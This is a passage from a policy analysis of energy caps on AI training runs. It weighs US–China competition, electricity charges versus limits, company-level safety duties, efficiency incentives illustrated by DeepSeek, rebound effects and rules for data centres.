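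These episodes show that a large company can stop particular kinds of training at short notice and carry on with the rest of its business, which is useful evidence for the stopping conditions in an energy permission. But the companies stopped because of how their models had behaved. The size of the runs had little to do with it, so a regulator monitoring only electricity use would have had no reason to intervene.

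The pauses are poor evidence about the effects of a permanent cap. A 100-megawatt cluster uses 34 GWh in two weeks. Leaving it idle for that long would waste $45 million of chip time, which a company can absorb without changing its plans. It keeps its staff, its chips and its orders for new data centres because it expects to start again. Under a permanent limit, it would have to reconsider all of these, and it would have time to find ways around the rule. The companies also decided what to stop and when to resume, so they could choose the interruptions that cost them least.

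### Would a domestic limit hand the lead to others?

The main objection to any national limit is that foreign developers would ignore it. If American companies stopped at 100 GWh and Chinese companies did not, the United States could lose its commercial lead and its influence over how people build the most capable systems. The AI Futures Project accepts that this limits what one country can do. It estimates that pacing by the United States alone could gain a year or so at most, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

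The group still thinks a domestic limit is worthwhile, partly because American progress helps Chinese developers, who train on the outputs of American models and use algorithms that American researchers discovered. If the leading American models improve more slowly, they have less to copy. The group puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely.

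Weak security at American companies strengthens the argument. The group believes these companies cannot yet keep out a determined foreign government, so China might obtain a superhuman model soon after they built it. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States further ahead when the lead matters most. If Chinese dominance looked imminent, the government could lift the limit.

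The four-to-eight-month estimate fits the public test results reasonably well. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out six months earlier. The one-year estimate is much less reliable. It depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying, which outsiders cannot observe directly. It also comes from a group that favours slowing down.

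Even if China adopted an identical law, its developers could keep enlarging runs like those for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 for some time before they needed permission, whereas the largest American runs would need it at once. Epoch AI estimates that Qwen3-Max took about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and Kimi K2.5 about 5.8 × 10^24. On H100s, either run would use far less than 100 GWh.

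All of this applies most strongly to a cap that nobody can exceed. Under a permission rule, an American developer that meets the safety standard can keep training larger models, so the rule would reduce the national lead mainly through the time each decision takes. With a lead of four to eight months, a two-week decision would do little damage, but a six-month decision could erase most of the lead.

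The US government has shown no interest in a slowdown. President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", and a few days later, in late September, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). He and the heads of six technology companies did sign an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

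The AI Futures Project reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. Amodei's September essay also called for coordination within the industry and between countries, though Anthropic committed only to hosting evaluators. Altman agreed that the frontier needs pacing, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. These statements suggest that some companies would accept restrictions that also bound their competitors, though none of them endorses a limit on electricity. A company already in the lead also has an obvious interest in rules that keep others from catching up.

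### A charge per kilowatt-hour

A government could put a price on training electricity instead of limiting it. The AI Futures Project mentions taxes among the possible ways to pace development, without suggesting a rate. The economist Martin Weitzman set out the classic comparison in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), which asks whether a regulator who is unsure of firms' costs should set a price or a limit. His result, in simplified notation, is:

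advantage of a charge = s² × (c − b) ÷ (2 × c²)

Here s² measures the regulator's uncertainty about what it costs firms to cut back, c is how steeply the cost of each further cut rises, and b is how steeply the harm from each extra unit rises. The charge does better if c is larger than b, and the limit does better if b is larger.

Suppose a regulator sets an energy charge that it expects will keep a training run to 100 GWh, but the developer values the model more than expected and uses 180 GWh. If each extra gigawatt-hour does only slightly more harm than the last, the regulator's mistake does little damage and the developer gets a valuable model. If dangerous abilities appear somewhere between 100 and 180 GWh, the mistake could be very serious, and a fixed limit of 100 GWh would have prevented it.

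A charge therefore suits a rule meant to save electricity. A gigawatt-hour burdens the grid about equally whichever model it trains, so b is close to zero, and the charge could cover inference too. The case for a limit is stronger when the goal is safety, because some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. But a limit helps only if the regulator sets it below the size at which models become dangerous, which nobody knows.

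A charge would also have to be very high to change a developer's plans. Doubling the cost of a 100 GWh run would take a charge of about $1.33 per kilowatt-hour, nearly 17 times the assumed price of the electricity. The charge per operation would fall every year as chips became more efficient. A developer with enough money could pay the charge and train without showing that its run was safe, unless the law also made the safety standard compulsory.

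### Rules for companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would place safety duties on the company. In their example, a law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The duties could range from publishing information about risks to the kind of constant inspection nuclear power plants face, and Ball and Ramakrishnan do not choose between them.

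This approach removes several reasons to rearrange training. A covered company gains nothing by stopping at 99 GWh, splitting a run or shifting work to inference, because its duties stay the same. Nobody has to decide when an updated model becomes a new one, since the company could report at regular intervals on any new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it finds. The rules could also address risks that don't depend on a model's size, such as the theft of an important algorithm, sabotage by an employee, or many small models working together.

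A company could try to evade the rule by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. The paper argues that courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in areas such as banking and labour law, and that so few firms work at the frontier that this would be obvious. It takes more seriously the objection that smaller companies might eventually build dangerous models too, but offers no good answer beyond preparing critical infrastructure for attacks.

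The billion-dollar line is also much higher than it may appear. A billion dollars spent renting H100s at two dollars an hour would buy 500 million chip-hours, which use about 750 GWh. A company that spent $900 million this way could make six runs of 110 GWh without coming under the law. The paper discusses triggers that combine both approaches, such as covering any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A legislator could do the same with energy by imposing general safety duties on every company above a spending line and requiring permission for any single run above 100 GWh, no matter who carries it out.

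## Would the cap lead to more energy-efficient AI?

An energy cap could push AI research towards efficiency if enough developers who reach the limit get more training out of each kilowatt-hour, rather than applying for permission to exceed the limit or moving work elsewhere. That depends on how close developers are to the limit, and on whether researchers can find better methods without very large runs.

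### What a binding limit rewards

Newer chips and 8-bit arithmetic get more operations from the same electricity. A sparse model, or mixture of experts, uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it needs less arithmetic than an ordinary model of the same size. Better data lets a model learn as much from less text.

A more efficient data centre would also leave more of a capped energy allowance for training. Ebert, Alder and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Climate, and Regulation*, give the average power usage effectiveness (PUE) of the world's data centres as 1.58 in 2023. PUE is a site's total energy divided by the energy its computers use. At 1.58, 63 GWh of a 100 GWh allowance reaches the computers. Lowering the ratio to 1.2 would raise that to 83 GWh, enough for almost a third more training.

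Developers already have good reasons to want most of these improvements. At the prices used earlier, a 100 GWh run costs about $133 million, including $8 million for electricity. A method that halves the computation saves about $66 million with or without a cap. Cutting only electricity use by a fifth saves $1.6 million, about what the cluster costs for half a day. But under a binding limit, that cut would also let the developer do 25% more training without applying for permission. The cap therefore makes the biggest difference to improvements that save electricity but little else.

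Some of these energy savings would raise the total cost of training. Chips often use less energy per operation when they run more slowly. If slowing them by 10% cut their power by 20%, the run would take 11% longer and use 11% less electricity. That would save about $0.9 million on electricity but add about $15 million in chip time. A developer whose run was just over the limit might still slow its chips to comply.

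A limit far above a developer's needs gives it no new reason to save energy. DeepSeek's V3 run used roughly 4 GWh and could have used twenty times as much without needing permission under the example rule. The incentive is also weaker for a developer whose permission limits computing operations as well as energy, as in the 240 GWh example, because more efficient chips would lower its electricity bill but not let it do more computation.

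### Evidence from energy prices and standards

When something becomes scarce or expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation, and it is the expected effect of the cap. David Popp's *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002) compared US patents from 1970 to 1994 with energy prices. Higher prices led to more patents in energy technologies, and more than half of the effect came within five years.

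Richard Newell, Adam Jaffe and Robert Stavins studied air conditioners and water heaters in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* (1999). Energy prices changed the direction of innovation for some products but not for others, and innovation responded more to prices after the government required energy labels. The overall rate of innovation did not depend on prices or regulations, and a sizeable share of the efficiency gains would have happened anyway.

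These results support the idea that an energy limit could redirect engineers' effort, but they are weaker evidence that it would produce more innovation overall. Household appliances also differ from AI because a water heater only has to heat water, while an AI developer can use any energy saved to train a stronger model.

Export controls on chips are a closer comparison. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which those affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But companies that expect to lose a supplier may invest in making their own chips, which won't necessarily be more energy-efficient.

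### DeepSeek and the chip controls

DeepSeek is the usual example of a developer that became efficient because it had to. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections, which it could sell legally in China until the United States tightened the rules a year later.

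The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the model's full training took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares this with 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well as DeepSeek-V3 or worse. At 1.5 kilowatts per GPU, the two runs would have used about 4 and 46 GWh.

Much of the saving came from sparsity. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, training it on 14.8 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, compared with 6 × 10^25 if it used every parameter for every token. This eighteenfold difference overstates the benefit, because a model that used all its parameters would probably be stronger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate of about twofold for the saving from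 sparse designs at equal performance.

The reported chip-hours are plausible. Ordinary scaling formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predict about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's figure. The dispute is mainly over what the $5.6 million leaves out. DeepSeek's report says the figure excludes earlier research and test runs. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate by the consultancy SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek and its parent company had 50,000 recent Nvidia chips and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. That sum is almost 300 times the cost of the V3 run, but it covers equipment the companies could use for many models.

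It is also unclear how much of the efficiency came from scarcity. Several of DeepSeek's methods suit chips with slow connections, which is good evidence that the controls influenced its engineering. But CSIS finds that the gains were in line with the industry's existing trend, and that American companies had privately discovered some of the same methods. DeepSeek's parent, a trading firm experienced in making its computers run faster, owned more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before the controls began.

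DeepSeek did more than improve efficiency in response to the controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that US officials say DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. American companies also accuse it of copying their models' capabilities by training on the models' outputs. If the companies are right, some of the computing behind DeepSeek's results took place in other companies' data centres.

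Later evidence supports the claim about the chip type. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* reports that the research group Unemployment Labs recovered traces of the random numbers that set a model's starting parameters. The pattern depends on the chip, and V4's matches Blackwell. The match does not show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law, since a Chinese company may be able to rent them abroad. According to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*, the group estimates that the larger version, V4-Pro, needed thousands of these chips for two to three months.

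DeepSeek also trained on a larger scale once it could. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, lists 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens for V4-Pro. By the same rule, training it took almost three times as many operations as training V3. The company used its efficiency gains to build a stronger model.

### Whether efficiency research needs large runs

An energy cap could slow the research it is meant to encourage if researchers need large runs to discover better methods. The published record suggests that they have needed little electricity. Of the 36 innovations that Barnett catalogued, the one that needed the most computation was a method that trains a model to predict several tokens at once. All the experiments in its original paper took 3.85 × 10^23 operations, or about 0.4 GWh at the H100 rate. At the same rate, the experiments that introduced the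 Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, would take about 40 kWh.

On these figures, every innovation in the catalogue would have fallen well below the example rule's notice line. But the catalogue covers only published experiments, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites industry researchers who say that many ideas that work in small experiments do poorly in large ones. It adds that nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of compute holds back frontier research.

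Gundlach and colleagues found a different reason for concern. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team removed improvements from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and together the tested improvements accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

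The team then compared how different designs improve as compute grows. Transformers pulled steadily further ahead of the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, the main earlier design for language. Extending the trend to a typical 2023 training run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations gave these gains:

| Source of the gain | Estimated saving in compute |
|---|---|
| Moving from LSTMs to Transformers | 352-fold |
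| Dividing compute better between model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that work equally well at any scale | 2.6-fold |
| Combined | about 3,360-fold |

At only 10^16 operations, the combined gain could be as low as twentyfold. The two largest contributions depend on scale and make up 88% of the total when measured logarithmically, so that equal multiples count equally. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress, and warn that small experiments might not reveal a method that helps only in large runs.

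The study extrapolates far beyond its experiments, in which the Transformers had at most 29 million parameters. The result is also sensitive to how quickly LSTMs improve with compute. The study did not test better data, reinforcement learning or anything invented after 2023.

The finding also does not show that a 100 GWh limit would be tight enough to matter. A run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations needs only about 13,000 kilowatt-hours on H100s, and the limit would let researchers test ideas at almost 8,000 times that scale without permission. The finding is more worrying for a ban at MIRI's level of 10^24 operations, though even that threshold is about 77 times the size of this run. A 100 GWh limit would mainly hinder methods whose advantages appear only above 10^26 operations, and nobody knows how many such methods exist.

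*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a deliberately extreme formula to show what such dependence on scale could mean:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further to 200 adds nothing until T grows too. If AI progress works this way, better algorithms would eventually stop increasing capability under a cap.

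The same paper offers another explanation for the historical pattern: researchers may have developed methods that suit large runs because companies were making their runs larger. A cap would give researchers a reason to look for methods that suit smaller runs. Barnett likewise thinks scarcity could shift research towards ideas that need less compute both to discover and to use.

A regulator would need to know which explanation is right. If only the improvements that work at any scale continued at their historical pace, algorithmic efficiency would rise by about 9% a year (2.6-fold over eleven years). With chips improving by 40% a year, a fixed energy limit would loosen about 3.6-fold in three years, instead of the 74-fold calculated earlier. The 9% figure is a pessimistic extreme because it assumes that researchers would not adapt, but it shows how uncertain any schedule for lowering the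 limit would be.

A limit of around 100 GWh seems more likely to redirect efficiency research than to stop it. It would encourage the few companies near the limit to save energy, without restricting everyone else's experiments. Neither DeepSeek's history nor the economic studies give much reason to expect far faster efficiency gains across the industry.

### When efficiency works against safety

DeepSeek's V3 is comparable to Llama 3.1 405B but took 4 GWh to train instead of 46. This saving reduces demand on the grid, which is one possible aim of the cap, but it makes capable models harder to identify, which is another, because the training run falls below the notice threshold.

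The regulator can close part of the gap by pairing the energy limit with a limit on operations. But this also removes part of the reward for efficiency:

| Improvement | Energy limit alone | Once a compute limit binds |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that use less electricity | More training | No more training |
| Better cooling | More training | No more training |
| 8-bit arithmetic | More training | No more training |
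| Sparse models | A more capable model | A more capable model |
| Better training data | A more capable model | A more capable model |

Tying the energy cap to safety standards therefore weakens the incentive for the efficiency improvements that least undermine a safety rule, such as cleaner cooling. Better algorithms undermine it more because they can help someone build a dangerous model on a small cluster. *The Closing Window* warns that if algorithms keep improving, developers could eventually train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor, or even on a single consumer chip. Limits on compute would then stop working.

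Better algorithms also spread. CSIS reports that American researchers reproduced some of DeepSeek's results soon after DeepSeek published them. If a cap led a large company to publish a method that cut training energy tenfold, developers who had never been near the limit could use it too. A small group could then use 10 GWh to train a model that had previously needed 100 GWh and a safety review.

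Keeping efficient methods secret would slow their spread, but it would also waste electricity and leave outside researchers with less to study. Lowering the energy limit would bring the more efficient models back into the safety review, but it would punish developers for saving energy. A regulator could keep an energy limit to curb electricity use and rely on capability tests for safety, but then the limit would no longer provide early warning, which was the reason for tying it to safety standards.

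### Whether total electricity use would fall

A limit on final training runs would affect a small part of AI's electricity use. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final runs took 5.7% of OpenAI's 2024 compute budget, while research and development took 64.5%. If energy use is proportional to spending, halving the electricity for final runs would have lowered the company's total by less than 3%. EPRI reports a roughly equal split between training and inference, but its wider definition of training includes all the experiments.

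Inference is also hard to measure. Bornstein and Bedi estimated 0.85 GWh a day for OpenAI. Ebert and colleagues (2026) cite estimates of 18 watt-hours for a medium-length GPT-5 answer and 2.5 billion ChatGPT requests a day, which multiply to 45 GWh a day, more than fifty times as much. That would use all the power OpenAI's computing fleet could draw at the end of 2025 and leave none for research, so 18 watt-hours cannot be the average for all requests. The true total is probably well above 0.85 GWh a day and well below 45.

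If a cap limits the electricity a company can use for one training run, the company may use the rest for other work, since it still has the chips and the power contract. Total consumption would fall only if the cap led companies to build fewer data centres or leave chips idle.

Efficiency gains can also raise demand. Economists call this the rebound effect, and measure it as:

rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

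Suppose an AI service uses 300 GWh a year and a new method halves the energy per answer. The expected saving is 150 GWh. If cheaper answers lead people to ask for 50% more of them, the service uses 225 GWh, and the rebound is 50%. If they ask for three times as many, it uses 450 GWh, and the rebound is 200%. The more efficient method has then increased electricity use. This extreme case is called the Jevons paradox.

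The size of the rebound depends on what the improvement saves. If electricity is about 6% of the cost of running AI chips, as in the earlier rental example, halving the electricity alone lowers the total cost by only 3%, so demand is unlikely to grow much. An algorithm that halves the computation nearly halves the total cost. The improvements that save the most energy per answer could therefore produce the largest rebound.

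Training has shown a similar pattern. Dario Amodei, whom CSIS quotes, argues that companies put their savings into training smarter models because greater intelligence is so valuable. A binding cap would prevent this within a single run, but a company could still spend the savings on more runs or more inference.

DeepSeek's V4 shows how this could happen with inference. For inputs of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token that the earlier V3.2 needed. Total computation would still grow if people used more than 3.7 times as many tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* presents the saving as a way to make longer tasks and more reasoning practical, so increased use is part of the purpose. In tests described in the 2026 paper by Ebert and colleagues, reasoning models used on average 30 times as much energy as models without reasoning.

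Total energy use can rise even when each query uses less. The paper reports Google's figures of 0.3 watt-hours for a search in 2009 and 0.24 for a typical prompt to its Gemini model in 2025. Over the same period, searches grew from 792 billion to about 5 trillion a year. If every search in 2025 had used Gemini, the total would have risen from about 240 to 1,200 GWh. But people had many other reasons to search more, so this does not measure how much extra use the efficiency gain caused. The paper says the Jevons effect, in which greater efficiency raises total use, is hard to prove for AI because developers publish so little about their total energy use.

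### Rules aimed at data centres

A government that wants to reduce AI's electricity use or emissions can regulate data centres instead of training runs. These rules also cover inference, though most don't account for how efficient the models are.

| Rule | What it applies to | Covers inference? | Benefit from a more efficient model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy cap per run | Electricity for one model's training | No | More training under the limit |
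| AI Act documentation | Records of training energy | No | None |
| Germany's Energy Efficiency Act | Buildings, waste heat and power sources | Yes | None from the building targets |
| Singapore's allocation | New data-centre capacity | Yes | More work from the same capacity |
| Clean Cloud Act | Emissions from a site's electricity | Yes | A smaller charge |
| Texas pause | New grid approvals | Yes | More work at existing sites |

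Of the existing rules in the table, only the AI Act's documentation duty applies to individual models. It requires developers of general-purpose models to record only the energy used in training, and for high-risk systems it requires only a record of training compute. A voluntary code adds the compute used for inference. The records go to authorities bound by confidentiality, so customers cannot use them to choose a more efficient model. A public label might have more effect, given how the appliance market responded to labelling.

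Germany's act sets PUE targets between 1.2 and 1.5, depending on a data centre's age. It also requires data centres to run on 50% renewable electricity, rising to 100% from January 2027, and to tell customers each year how much energy their work used. Singapore aims for a PUE of 1.3 or less within ten years of its 2024 roadmap.

PUE does not measure whether a data centre's computers do useful work. Suppose a site's computers use 100 GWh a year and its cooling and other equipment use 30 GWh, so its PUE, the ratio of total energy to computing energy, is 1.3. Better software then cuts computing energy to 50 GWh, and the other equipment's use falls to 20 GWh. Total use drops from 130 to 70 GWh, but the PUE rises to 1.4 and the site misses a target of 1.3. Data centres also do not always meet these targets. Ebert and colleagues reported in 2024 that most Chinese data centres had a PUE between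 1.4 and 2.0, although policy required 1.3 by 2021.

Singapore's government chooses which operators may add data-centre capacity and considers their energy efficiency. A site with a fixed 50-megawatt supply can use at most 438 GWh a year, whatever it runs. If its models become twice as efficient, it can serve twice as many customers without using more electricity. A capacity limit therefore keeps the site's total electricity use below a fixed ceiling even if efficiency gains increase demand. A limit per training run cannot do this, though companies facing a capacity limit can still build in other countries.

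The 2026 pause on grid approvals in Texas is a blunter version of the same idea. It delays new demand, but developers can keep training at sites that already have power or build elsewhere. While connections are scarce, companies have a reason to use their existing ones more efficiently, but also to build their own gas plants, which could increase emissions.

The Clean Cloud Act, a US Senate bill introduced in 2025, would charge data centres for emissions above a standard that tightens over time. This targets environmental harm more directly than a limit in kilowatt-hours. A 100 GWh training run produces about 40,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, but 5,000 tonnes on one that emits 50. Both runs count the same under an energy cap, whereas a charge on emissions gives the developer a reason to choose the cleaner grid for both training and inference.
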